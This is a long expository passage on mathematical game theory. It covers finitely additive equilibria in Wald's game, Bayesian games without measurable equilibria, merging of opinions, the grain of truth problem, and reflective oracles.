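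A finitely additive strategy can do better by giving each remainder on division by $2^k$ probability $2^{-k}$, for every $k$. Player 2 can find player 1 only if their numbers have the same remainder, which has probability $2^{-k}$. Since this holds for every $k$, the probability that player 2 finds player 1 is 0, even for a pessimist. Not every diffuse strategy achieves this. If player 1's strategy gives every set probability 0 or 1 and player 2 uses the same strategy, some joint distribution makes player 2 certain to find player 1.

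Capraro makes the choice of rule part of the game. Suppose player 2 writes $-n$ instead of $n$, so that player 1 wins if the sum of the two numbers is positive. Capraro then fixes a *loading*, a finitely additive probability function on all the integers that gives a set the same probability after it is shifted. The players may use only strategies that are compatible with the loading, in the sense that the order of averaging does not matter.

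For every $s$ from 0 to 1, some loading gives the positive integers probability $s$. If both players could choose from all the integers, the value would be $2s-1$, because shifting the loading by the opponent's number never changes the probability of a positive sum. For Wald's game, Capraro chooses a loading that treats positive and negative numbers alike, so $s=1/2$ and the value is 0. This choice is reasonable, but the loading that makes the game fair is not part of the rules of Wald's game. According to Flesch and colleagues, Capraro and Marco Scarsini later used weighted averages of the orders to prove that equilibria exist in a class of games, not necessarily zero-sum, whose payoffs depend on an algebraic operation.

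### An equilibrium for every game

A more general approach obtains the joint distribution from finite versions of the game. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) proves that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies, however many players and moves it has. One can restrict each player to a finite set of moves, find an equilibrium, and then enlarge the sets so that every move is eventually included. A limit of these equilibria assigns a probability to every set of combined moves, so every player's average payoff is well defined.

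In 1950 Samuel Karlin claimed that every zero-sum game on the unit square with a bounded measurable payoff has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies. The claim is false, and in 1970 Elena Yanovskaya traced the error to an implicit use of Fubini's theorem.

In the finite versions of Wald's game, each player names the largest number available. The limit gives player 1 a payoff of +1, 0 or −1, depending on whose largest number is higher as the sets of available numbers grow. Other equilibria, which do not come from finite versions, have payoffs anywhere between −1 and +1. These payoffs are possible because an equilibrium only requires that neither player can gain by switching to a particular number, and any particular number loses to a diffuse strategy.

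The theorem therefore does not give Wald's game a value. In a finite zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoff, and a player can guarantee it by using an equilibrium strategy, but neither is true in Wald's game. In the equilibrium with payoff +1, player 1 also does better than they would by playing any single number the strategy might pick, since each of those numbers would give player 1 a payoff of −1 against the same opposing strategy.

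Whitmeyer (2026), in *TANSTAAFE* (the letters stand for "There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium"), points out another cost. Each player either shows a side of a coin or names a whole number. Two coins give ordinary matching pennies. A player who names $n$ receives

$$r_n=\frac{n}{2(n+1)}$$

from an opponent who shows a coin. If both name numbers, the one with the larger number receives the difference between the two amounts. The amounts start at 1/4 and rise towards 1/2, so each number is strictly worse than the next one, whatever the opponent does.

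If rational players ignored all the numbers and tossed their coins, either could collect 25 cents by naming 1, but their payoffs in a zero-sum game cannot both be at least 25 cents. Whitmeyer proves that no solution concept can cover every bounded game, meet a basic consistency condition for zero-sum games, and always ignore the whole set of strictly dominated moves. A solution concept can still ignore each of these moves individually. In this game, the resulting equilibrium gives each number probability 0 but the set of all numbers probability 1.

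Ordinary strategies do better here than in Wald's game. Naming 9 guarantees a loss of less than 5 cents, and naming larger numbers reduces the possible loss towards zero. The value is therefore 0, but no ordinary strategy guarantees it, because the opponent can always name a number large enough to cause a small average loss. So a zero-sum game can have a value without either player having an optimal strategy.

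### When an infinite game has a value

The best-known sufficient conditions for both are that the sets of moves are compact and the payoff function is jointly continuous, meaning that small changes to both moves together change the payoff only slightly. As Khan and colleagues recount, Jean Ville proved in 1938 that a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in countably additive strategies if each player picks a number from 0 to 1 and the payoff is jointly continuous. In 1952 Irving Glicksberg extended the result to any finite number of players and to compact Hausdorff spaces, which include all closed and bounded sets in ordinary space.

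For a zero-sum game, the conditions allow a finite approximation:

1. For any $\varepsilon>0$, compactness and continuity provide a finite set of moves for each player such that replacing any move by a suitable one from the set changes the payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the opponent does.
2. The game restricted to these sets has a value $v_\varepsilon$, by von Neumann's theorem.
3. In the full game, player 1's optimal strategy from the restricted game guarantees at least $v_\varepsilon-\varepsilon$, and player 2's holds player 1 to at most $v_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$.
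4. The two guarantee levels therefore differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, they are equal. Compactness also ensures that the approximate strategies have limits, which are optimal.

Wald's game fails at the first step, because a finite set of numbers contains no good substitute for the numbers above it. Adding "infinity" as a move makes the set compact, but the payoff cannot be continuous there, because player 1 can stay ahead or stay behind as both numbers grow. If infinity beats every number and ties with itself, both players should name it, and the value is 0. This game has a value despite its discontinuous payoff, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

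Compactness without continuity is not enough. Milchtaich, in *Best-Response Equilibrium*, describes a game from Ville's 1938 paper in which each player picks a number from 0 to 1. The larger number wins, except that exactly 1 loses to everything below it. Each player wants to be just below 1 but closer to it than the other, so the guarantee levels are again −1 and +1. (In a less extreme example that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, they are 1/3 and 3/7.)

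Milchtaich avoids choosing an order by evaluating each move against the opponent's strategy, without assigning a payoff to the pair of strategies. In a best-response equilibrium, moves that fall short of the best achievable payoff by any fixed amount must have probability 0. In Ville's game, both players can choose "just below 1", a strategy that gives probability 1 to every interval from a smaller number up to, but not including, 1. Against that strategy, every move has an average payoff of −1, so no move is better than any other, and both players expect to lose.

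Another sufficient condition does not mention closeness between moves. It uses functions that take finitely many values, each on a finite union of sets of the form "player 1's move is in $A$ and player 2's is in $B$". If such functions can approximate the payoff to within any $\varepsilon$ for all pairs of moves at once, independence determines the average payoff completely, and Flesch and colleagues show that all their guarantee levels are then equal. This is less of an extension than it seems, because games with such payoffs are equivalent in all essentials to games with compact sets of moves and continuous payoffs, according to *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2025). The approximation condition is not necessary either. The hiding game has value 1, although its payoff depends on whether two numbers are exactly equal, which no such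 function can approximate closely.

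## Games of incomplete information with no equilibrium

Wald's game has no equilibrium in ordinary strategies because each player can always name a larger number. A game with only two moves per player can also lack an equilibrium if the players have private information and could learn infinitely many different things. Economists who model auctions, bargaining and markets routinely assume that rational players with a common prior have an equilibrium to play. John Harsányi proved in 1967 that they do in finite games.

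### Types and common priors

In a *Bayesian game*, chance picks a state, and each player learns something about it before choosing a move. A player's *type* is what the player has learned, together with the resulting beliefs. The players have a *common prior* if their beliefs all come from conditioning the same probability function on different information. In a card game, for example, the common prior makes every deal equally likely, and a player's type is their hand. A strategy gives a move, possibly a random one, for every type. In a *Bayesian equilibrium*, no player could expect to do better with a different move, given what they have learned and the other players' strategies.

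Harsányi's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every Bayesian game with finitely many players, moves and states. To prove it, one can treat each type as a separate player and apply John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In finite games, it also makes no difference whether players choose a whole strategy before they learn their types or a move afterwards.

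With uncountably many states, each type may have probability zero, so a strategy can be excellent on average and still bad for some types. The average is an integral, which may not exist if the strategy is not measurable, so game theorists usually require equilibrium strategies to be measurable.

### Two players and an endless sequence

Simon gave the first counterexample in 2003, in *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria*. Three players play a variant of matching pennies, and the state is a sequence of a's and b's that is infinite in both directions. One player cannot distinguish the sequence from its reflection about position 0, and the other two cannot distinguish it from its reflection about the point midway between positions 0 and 1. Reflecting the sequence about one point and then the other shifts it by one place, so each player's best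 move depends on an endless chain of other choices. Simon proved that the game has many equilibria, none of which is measurable.

Measurable strategies can still come as close to an equilibrium of Simon's game as one likes. *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* (Hellman 2012) presents a two-player game, adapted from Yehuda Levy's game about overlapping generations, in which they cannot. The version below is close to one in Friedenberg and Meier's (2015) *Online Appendix*.

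Chance makes one of the two players *active*, each with probability 1/2, and produces an endless sequence of fair coin tosses. The active player sees the whole sequence, and the other player sees all of it except the first toss. Neither can tell who is active, because both see an endless sequence. Each player then chooses U or D. Only the active player receives a payoff, which depends on the first toss and both moves:

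| First toss | Active player's move | Payoff if the other plays U | Payoff if the other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | U | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tails | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tails | D | 1 | 0 |

A player's move affects their own payoff only if they are active, so each player should choose as if they were active. Let $q$ be the probability that the other player chooses U. After heads, U is better if $q > 0.3$ and D is better if $q < 0.3$. After tails, D is better if $q > 0.7$ and U is better if $q < 0.7$. So if the other player's move is certain, the active player should match it after heads and do the opposite after tails.

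If player 1 sees HTTH…, player 1 wants to match what player 2 does on seeing TTH…. A player 2 who sees TTH… also chooses as if active, and wants to do the opposite of what player 1 does on seeing TH…. That move depends on what player 2 does on seeing H…, and so on along the *orbit* of the sequence, meaning all the sequences one gets by repeatedly dropping the first toss.

If the chain stopped after 100 tosses, the last player could choose either move, and everyone else could work out theirs by counting tails. They would choose the same move as the last player if the number of tails was even, and the opposite move if it was odd. But an endless sequence almost surely contains infinitely many tails, so the number is neither even nor odd and this method can't determine anyone's move.

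This is why no measurable strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose no player could gain more than 0.01 by changing their move, whatever they have seen. Call a player *undecided* on a sequence if they play U with probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

1. If the other player is decided, $q$ is at least 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7. The wrong move then costs at least 0.2 if the player is active, and at least 0.1 on average. To lose at most 0.01, the player must choose it with probability at most 0.1. So a player can be undecided on a sequence only if the other is undecided once the first toss is dropped.
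2. No $q$ is less than 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7. A player is therefore decided on at least one of any two sequences that differ only in the first toss. This makes each player's probability of being undecided at most half of the other's, so both probabilities are zero.
3. Almost surely, then, the players match after heads and do the opposite after tails all the way along the chain. Changing any single toss in a sequence reverses the move that the player favours.
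4. Let $A$ be the set of sequences on which player 1 favours U. If $A$ is measurable, some event $C$ that depends only on the first $n$ tosses almost coincides with it, as in the proof of Lévy's theorem. Now reverse toss $n+1$ in every sequence. This leaves $C$ unchanged but turns $A$ into its complement, up to probability zero. $C$ would then almost coincide with both $A$ and its complement, which is impossible.

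Hellman adds that sufficiently small changes to the payoffs or to the players' beliefs do not restore an equilibrium.

### Doing well on average

The players can still do very well on average. Suppose each looks for the first run of ten heads, counts the tails before it, and plays U if the count is even and D if it is odd. This rule is measurable, and it gives the right response to the other player unless the sequence begins with ten heads, which has probability 1/1,024. A player who changed strategy in advance would gain at most about 0.00015 on average, and looking for a long enough run makes the possible gain arbitrarily small.

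But a player who sees ten heads followed by an odd number of tails before the next such run knows that the other will play D. Under the rule, this player plays U, which earns nothing if they are active, while D would earn 0.3. If the rule made an exception here, players who see one more toss in front of this sequence would have to change their play in response, and the problem would pass to players who see longer sequences.

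Hellman and Levy study this gap between the two stages of a game in *Equilibria existence in Bayesian games* (2021). The players in Hellman's game have approximate equilibria of every accuracy before they learn anything, but none afterwards, because some of them will know that they could do much better by switching strategies.

Simon and Tomkowicz (2018), in *A Bayesian Game without ϵ-equilibria*, compare the few types that do badly to a firewall, and describe a three-player game in which no firewall works. Each point $x$ in its space has two successors, $T_1x$ and $T_2x$, so the best responses form a branching tree. If we label the moves 0 and 1, the first player's move $c(x)$ must almost always obey

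$$c(x)=c(T_1x)+c(T_2x)+x^e \pmod 2,$$

where $x^e$ is the result of a fair coin toss at $x$.

Suppose we know some of the tosses at each successor, and the less likely moves there then have probabilities $a$ and $b$. The two successors are independent, so the less likely move at $x$ has probability $a+b-2ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1/3, this is 4/9. Combining two uncertain moves therefore increases the uncertainty, but in a chain nothing restores it, and rare exceptions can gradually reduce it to zero.

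Although an approximate equilibrium may violate the rule at up to 0.4 percent of points, Simon and Tomkowicz prove that the less likely move keeps an average probability of at least 1/3, however many tosses one knows. For a measurable strategy, that average would have to tend to zero as one learns more tosses. So no measurable strategies come within 1/1000 of an equilibrium, even on average. This threshold is very strict, since some payoffs are as high as 2,000, but the result does show that measurable strategies cannot get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Levy (2020) notes in *On games without approximate equilibria* that the game also answers a question about games in general, by showing that bounded payoffs that vary continuously with each player's strategy separately do not guarantee approximate equilibria.

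### Equilibria whose payoffs have no average

All three games have equilibria in non-measurable strategies. In Hellman's game, one can construct them from the *common knowledge components*. The component of a state contains every state that some player considers possible, every state that some player thinks another might consider possible, and so on. Here one reaches them all by adding and dropping tosses at the front of the sequence, so each component is countable. Using the axiom of choice, we pick one type from each component and let it play U. All other moves in the component follow from the rule about heads and tails. (Types whose sequences eventually repeat may have to randomize, but there are only countably many of them.)

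In one respect this is a complete answer for the players. Each considers only three states possible, so each can calculate the expected payoff of every move and see that the one their strategy prescribes is best. Simon (2018), in *Locally finite knowledge structures*, argues that having players consider only finitely many states possible is important and desirable. Hellman and Levy also quote the game theorist Shmuel Zamir, who calls the stage before anyone learns anything "just an auxiliary construction for the analysis". If Zamir is right, it does not matter that the strategies have no average payoff.

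However, nobody can tell the players which equilibrium to play. Reversing every move in a component gives another equilibrium there, so the players must choose the same one of the two in each of uncountably many components. No measurable rule specifies this choice. Hellman excludes non-measurable strategies partly because nobody can construct them explicitly. In Simon's view, the dependence on the axiom of choice makes the existence of these equilibria "as much a philosophical issue as a mathematical one".

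The missing average also matters to anyone who has to decide in advance. In the equilibrium just described, the active player gets 1 if the other plays U. If the other plays D, the active player gets 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails. The event that the other plays U has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, like the lighting of Dorr's lamp, so the active player's average payoff could be anything from 0.5 to 1. An investor offered that payoff for 0.7 would not know whether the price was good.

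Such an investor can be part of the game. Hellman and Levy (2017), in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states*, add a player whose payoff is an average over the others' moves. The original players have no equilibrium in measurable strategies, and if they use non-measurable ones, the new player's payoff is undefined, so the enlarged game has no equilibrium, measurable or not. The published version of Hellman's paper, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), contains a game of this sort.

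We could give the investor an answer by extending the prior to the event that the other player plays U, with probability 1/2 independently of the tosses. The payoff is then worth 0.75. But this requires choosing the equilibrium first, and it fails in some Bayesian games, where no finitely additive probability that respects the players' information makes even an approximate equilibrium measurable. Players who consider infinitely many states possible can have the same problem as the investor. As *A Measure Theoretic Paradox from a continuous colouring rule* (2022) points out, they may be unable to evaluate a move because the others' strategies are not measurable within that set of states.

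### Smooth common knowledge

Hellman and Levy's 2017 paper identifies the structures that cause the trouble. They call common knowledge *smooth* if there is a Borel function $\psi$ for which

$$x \text{ and } y \text{ are in the same component}\iff \psi(x)=\psi(y).$$

In effect, $\psi$ gives each component its own label. When each component is countable, such a $\psi$ exists if and only if some Borel set contains exactly one state from each component. For example, suppose the state is a real number and two numbers are in the same component if they have the same digits after the decimal point. The interval $[0, 1)$ is then such a set. If two numbers are instead in the same component whenever their difference is rational, as in Vitali's construction, no such Borel set exists.

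Their theorem covers games in which each player considers only countably many states possible. If common knowledge is smooth, the game has a measurable equilibrium whatever the payoffs are. The Borel set provides a starting state in each component, and the same measurable procedure can then list the other states and choose an equilibrium in every component. If common knowledge is not smooth, one can choose beliefs and payoffs that keep the same common knowledge components but give a game with no measurable equilibrium, not even an approximate one. Other games with those components can still have equilibria. If every payoff is zero, for example, every strategy profile is an equilibrium.

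The 2021 paper proves that approximate equilibria, as judged before the players learn anything, still exist if the components are *hyperfinite*, meaning that a single reversible Borel transformation, repeated forwards and backwards, generates each of them. Hellman's game has hyperfinite components. The theorem does not cover Simon and Tomkowicz's game, which has no countable components.

### Bets that everyone expects to win

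Hellman and Levy think that games without smooth common knowledge are rare in applications, and that it takes conscious effort to come up with one. But their main illustration, a variant of an example by Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, is fairly simple. Chance picks a point from four line segments in the plane, according to a uniform prior. Player 1 learns the point's horizontal coordinate and player 2 learns its vertical one. The segments are placed so that each player is always left with two equally likely points.

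From any point $\omega_0$, we can move to the other point that player 1 considers possible, then to the other point that player 2 considers possible there, and so on. Every four moves shift the horizontal coordinate by a fixed irrational amount, wrapping around at the end of the segment, so the path never returns to its start. The component is therefore a chain $\ldots,\omega_{-1},\omega_0,\omega_1,\ldots$ endless in both directions.

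The component has no common prior, even though the whole space has one. A common prior on the component would have to make each point as probable as its neighbours, and so give infinitely many points the same probability. Countable additivity rules this out, as it does de Finetti's fair lottery. Yet once the players have learned their coordinates, it is common knowledge between them that the true point is in this component.

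The players can then agree on a bet that should be impossible. Player 2 pays player 1 the following amounts in dollars, where a negative amount is a payment in the other direction:

| Point | $\omega_{-2}$ | $\omega_{-1}$ | $\omega_0$ | $\omega_1$ | $\omega_2$ | $\omega_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 receives | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.875 |

The signs continue to alternate, and the amount at $\omega_n$ is $1-2^{-|n|}$. Player 1 cannot tell $\omega_2$ from $\omega_3$ and expects to gain about 6 cents. Player 2 cannot tell $\omega_1$ from $\omega_2$ and expects to gain 12.5 cents. Wherever the true point is, both players expect to gain, although the bet only moves money between them. If the chain had an end, a player there would know they were about to lose and would refuse. The player one step before the end could anticipate this and refuse too, and so on back along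 the chain.

Economists usually rule out such bets with a *no-trade theorem*. If both players expected to gain no matter what they learned, each would have a positive average gain under the common prior, which is impossible because their gains always add up to zero. This argument requires the bet to be measurable on the whole space. Here the bets on the separate components do not combine into a measurable bet, because they depend on which point in each component counts as $\omega_0$.

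Hellman and Levy disprove Aviad Heifetz's conjecture that players with a common prior would refuse to bet at both stages, even when the components have no common prior. If there is a common prior and common knowledge is smooth, almost every component has a common prior and permits no acceptable bet. If common knowledge is not smooth, then for some beliefs derived from a common prior, the players can find an acceptable bet on almost every component. It is less clear how they would draw up the contract, because they would have to agree on which point is $\omega_0$, and a proposal that depended on what one player had seen could reveal that player's information.

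### Beliefs with a common yardstick

An older condition guarantees equilibria in a different class of games. In 1985, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber assumed that the common prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the product of its marginals. This means that any event that would have probability zero if the players' types were drawn independently from those marginals also has probability zero under the prior.

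Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, extend this to players whose beliefs do not come from a common prior. Let $\eta_i(t_i,\cdot)$ be the beliefs of player $i$ with type $t_i$ about the other players' types and any unknown facts that affect payoffs. Their condition requires a single probability function $\nu$, which treats all the types and these facts as independent, such that

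$$\eta_i(t_i,\cdot)\ll \nu_{-i}\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every type } t_i.$$

Here $\nu_{-i}$ is $\nu$ without player $i$'s own type, and $\ll$ means "is absolutely continuous with respect to". Under this condition, a measurable equilibrium exists if the sets of moves are compact, the payoffs vary continuously with the moves, and each player's payoff has a bound that depends only on that player's type. In this equilibrium, every type without exception plays a best response.

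The proof replaces the game with one in which the types are independent draws from $\nu$, and adjusts the payoffs to compensate. Known theorems show that the new game has an equilibrium, though types of total probability zero may still be making mistakes in it. Correcting those mistakes does not affect anyone else, because every player's beliefs give probability zero to the types whose moves have changed. In Hellman's game, one correction can require others along the chain, because each player gives positive probability to particular types of the other. Across all the sequences a player might see, uncountably many types receive positive probability in this way, and no single probability function can give positive probability to all of them.

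The condition always holds when there are only countably many types. It also holds in some games without a common prior. For example, two players might each believe the other's type is normally distributed around half of their own. If they disagree about the variance, no common prior fits both players' beliefs, but the normal distribution still gives a suitable $\nu$.

The condition fails whenever two players observe the same continuously distributed quantity, such as an exact price, but such games can still have equilibria. If all the players see the price and nothing else is uncertain, each price gives an ordinary finite game, and one can choose an equilibrium for each price measurably. Common knowledge is smooth in this case, so Hellman and Levy's theorem applies even though Kojevnikov and Song's does not.

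## Whether Bayesian players learn to play an equilibrium

Even when a game has an equilibrium, the players need some reason to play it. A popular explanation is that Bayesian agents who play each other repeatedly learn to predict each other, and their best responses then form an equilibrium. The argument works if each player's prior gives enough weight to the others' actual behaviour. This is hard to arrange for ideal agents, because each one's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the others.

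### Merging of opinions

Let $Q$ be the probability function that really generates the data and $P$ the agent's prior, both countably additive. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about absolute continuity, which Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, takes as a starting point. If $P$ gives positive probability to every event to which $Q$ does, then with $Q$-probability 1

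$$\sup_A\big|P(A\mid h_t)-Q(A\mid h_t)\big|\to 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the record of the first $t$ observations and $A$ ranges over all measurable events, including events about the infinite future. The agent's forecasts *merge* with the truth.

The proof relies on absolute continuity, which guarantees that $Q$ has a density $f$ with respect to $P$. Given the record $h_t$, the density of the true forecasts with respect to the agent's is $f/f_t$, where $f_t$ is the agent's current expectation of $f$. By a version of Lévy's theorem, $f_t$ converges to $f$. The ratio therefore approaches 1, and the true forecasts and the agent's eventually give nearly the same probability to every event at once.

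*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applied this to games. The players repeat a game with finitely many moves. Each knows its own payoffs, sees every move, discounts future payoffs and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. If the true distribution of play is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's beliefs, their forecasts merge with the truth, and each player is then responding optimally to nearly correct forecasts. So for any $\varepsilon>0$, play eventually resembles that of an *$\varepsilon$-equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy.

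The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* adds two qualifications. The players approach an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which usually has many equilibria when players are patient. They also learn only about moves that someone makes, so their beliefs about how an opponent would respond to any other move can stay wrong forever.

Without absolute continuity, players may learn nothing from repeated play. Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, and player 1 wins if the sides match. Player 1 is certain that player 2 tosses a coin with a one-third chance of heads each round, and player 2 is certain that player 1 tosses one with a two-thirds chance of heads. Both therefore show tails in every round. Player 2 always loses but still assigns probability 2/3 to winning the next round.

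### Learning the bias of a coin

Now suppose the opponent really does toss a coin with a fixed bias, say a 0.6 chance of heads, and the agent has a uniform prior over biases. After $h$ heads in $t$ tosses, its forecast for the next toss is

$$P(\text{heads}\mid h_t)=\frac{h+1}{t+2}.$$

If 600 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, the forecast is 0.5998. It converges to 0.6 with probability 1.

The forecasts still don't merge with the truth. Under the true process, the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.6 with probability 1, but the agent gives this event probability 0 before the first toss and after every later one. The disagreement extends to events that finitely many tosses will settle. After those 1,000 tosses, the agent gives a probability of only about 5 percent that the frequency over the next ten million will be between 0.599 and 0.601. The true probability is almost 1. More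 data will correct this forecast, but the agent will then make a similar mistake about some longer stretch.

This agent has learned enough to play well if it cares only about the next round, because it then needs only the next forecast. The same is true if it discounts the future at a fixed rate, because its forecasts for any fixed number of rounds also converge and rounds far in the future carry little weight. For example, if each round counts 90 percent as much as the one before, all the rounds after the next 100 together carry less than 0.003 percent of the total weight. If the agent's payoff depended on the long-run frequency, it would need full merging.

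The difference shows up in the speed of learning. According to *The speed of rational learning* (1999), forecast errors that shrink as fast as $1/t$ imply absolute continuity. This agent's errors typically shrink only like $1/\sqrt t$, so its expected squared errors are roughly proportional to $1/t$ and their sum grows without limit. The same sum is bounded for Solomonoff's predictor because it gives the true source a positive weight.

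Absolute continuity is thus more than some players need. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (Sandroni, 2000) replaces it with almost absolute continuity, which is necessary and sufficient for such convergence.

The opponent in the coin example is also unusually simple. If both players in matching pennies have a uniform prior over the other's bias, neither behaves like a coin. Suppose player 2 has shown heads in six of ten rounds. Player 1's forecast is 7/12, so player 1 shows heads for certain, while player 2 may think player 1 is about equally likely to show heads or tails. Each player expects random behaviour from an opponent who almost never randomizes. The long-run frequencies approach one half, as in the equilibrium, but the moves can follow obvious cycles.

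### The grain of truth problem

The simplest way to ensure absolute continuity is to give positive prior probability to the strategies the opponents actually use. Kalai and Lehrer call this a *grain of truth*. If all the players are Bayesian, those strategies are best responses to priors, so the prior must cover a class of strategies that contains the best responses to that prior.

Small classes of this kind exist. Suppose the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let $g_t$ be the strategy of cooperating for $t$ rounds or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defecting forever. The class consists of every $g_t$ together with $g_\infty$, which never defects first. Once either player has defected, every opponent in the class will defect in every later round,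 so the agent should too. Until then, the agent should cooperate unless the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon. Whatever the agent's prior over this class, its best response is therefore also in the class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. Suppose each round counts half as much as the one before. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating forever is worth 6 in total, and so is defecting forever. Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth

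$$5+0+\tfrac54+0+\tfrac5{16}+\cdots\approx 6.67.$$

An agent that is nearly certain it faces tit-for-tat will plan to alternate. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, so an opponent with a prior over that class assigns probability zero to the agent's strategy.

Adding the missing strategy usually creates new best responses that are missing too. If each player believes that the other remembers only the last $k$ rounds, the best response requires a longer memory. The set of all strategies contains every best response, but no prediction rule can learn to predict every strategy in it. For any prediction rule in matching pennies, some opponent always shows the side to which the rule assigns the lower probability.

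### Two impossibility results

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that the difficulty is general. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs and sets of strategies satisfy three conditions together:

- Players who use strategies from the sets learn to predict each other.
- The sets are rich, in that they contain certain simple variations on each of their members.
- Each player's set contains a best response to that player's beliefs.

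Matching pennies shows why. Suppose player 1's set contains a deterministic best response $s$. Computing the moves that beat $s$ is no harder than computing $s$ itself, so if the sets are rich, player 2's set contains a strategy that beats $s$ in every round. When the players use these two strategies, player 1 learns to predict player 2's moves but keeps losing. A best response would have started winning, so $s$ can't be a best response. Randomized strategies don't help if the set also contains a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomized one might make. Players randomize only between moves they think are equally good, so that deterministic strategy would also be a best response.

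The theorem is about priors over strategies and does not imply that learning fails. In variants of the coin-bias rule where players only approximately optimize, play approaches an approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, even though neither player's beliefs cover what the other is doing.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) makes no assumptions about the structure of the players' beliefs. The players play matching pennies repeatedly, with payoffs that differ slightly from the usual ones. The differences are drawn once from a continuous distribution, and each player knows only their own payoffs.

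For players who care only about the next round, the argument is short:

1. To randomize, a player must be exactly indifferent. If the player's forecast for heads is 0.127, for example, their payoffs must satisfy one particular equation.
2. There are only countably many finite records of play, and so only countably many forecasts the player could ever make. With probability 1, the payoffs satisfy none of the corresponding equations.
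3. Both players therefore choose a definite side in every round. If both also forecast well, each is nearly certain of the other's choice. But one of them is about to lose and would rather switch, so they can't both be forecasting well and choosing optimally.

Foster and Young extend this to players with any discount factor. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to an equilibrium.

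The failure depends on players optimizing exactly, so the argument doesn't apply to someone who tosses a coin whenever the two options are worth nearly the same. *Belief Learning* adds that play can still look like an equilibrium to an observer who knows the payoffs but not how the players' strategies depend on them.

The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* mentions infra-Bayesianism, which lets agents have partial models of the world, as a possible solution to the grain of truth problem. Another proposed solution is to construct a class that violates one of Nachbar's conditions.

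### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

The set of all computable strategies is a natural candidate for a large class, but a best response to a mixture of all of them is generally not computable. If two players predict each other by simulation, each also has to simulate the other's simulation, and neither ever finishes.

*Reflective oracles* remove this obstacle. According to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein developed them from ideas of Paul Christiano. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program $T$ may toss coins and put questions to the oracle $O$, including questions about $T$ itself. Let $\lambda_T(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$. Asked whether this exceeds a fraction $p$, the oracle must obey

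$$\lambda_T(1\mid x)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad \lambda_T(0\mid x)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}.$$

In all other cases it may answer at random.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

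The first proof that reflective oracles exist used the axiom of choice. Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm whose provisional answers converge to those of such an oracle, although nobody can tell when an answer has become final.

The class consists of every strategy that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can carry out. It contains its own best responses for the following reasons:

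1. Some programs run forever without choosing a move. The oracle's answers assign the missing probability to moves, so every program yields a complete strategy, and a computer can list them all.
2. Some strategy in the class behaves like a prior over the whole class. For every member, it gives each possible series of moves at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the member does.
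3. Given this prior, a program can use the oracle to estimate the values $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ of two moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks whether a second program, which outputs 1 with probability $\tfrac12\big(V(a)-V(b)+1\big)$, does so with probability above 1/2. If $a$ is better the answer is yes, and if $b$ is better it is no. If they are equally good the answer may be random, but either move is then a best response.

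Without the oracle, the third step can fail when the two values are equal, because a computer can estimate them more and more accurately without ever establishing that they are equal.

### When the players know the game

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use this class to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They prove that if Bayesian players with this prior repeat a game with computable payoffs, for every $\varepsilon>0$, play almost surely comes to resemble that of an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium and stays that way. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing each side about half the time. The 2016 paper stated a similar result without a full proof and wrongly required the players to know that the others are Bayesian.

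Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because some of its randomized strategies have no deterministic counterpart in the class. One of them queries the oracle in round $t$ for the move the $t$-th program on the list would make, and makes the opposite move. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it makes a move that the randomized strategy would never make in that round.

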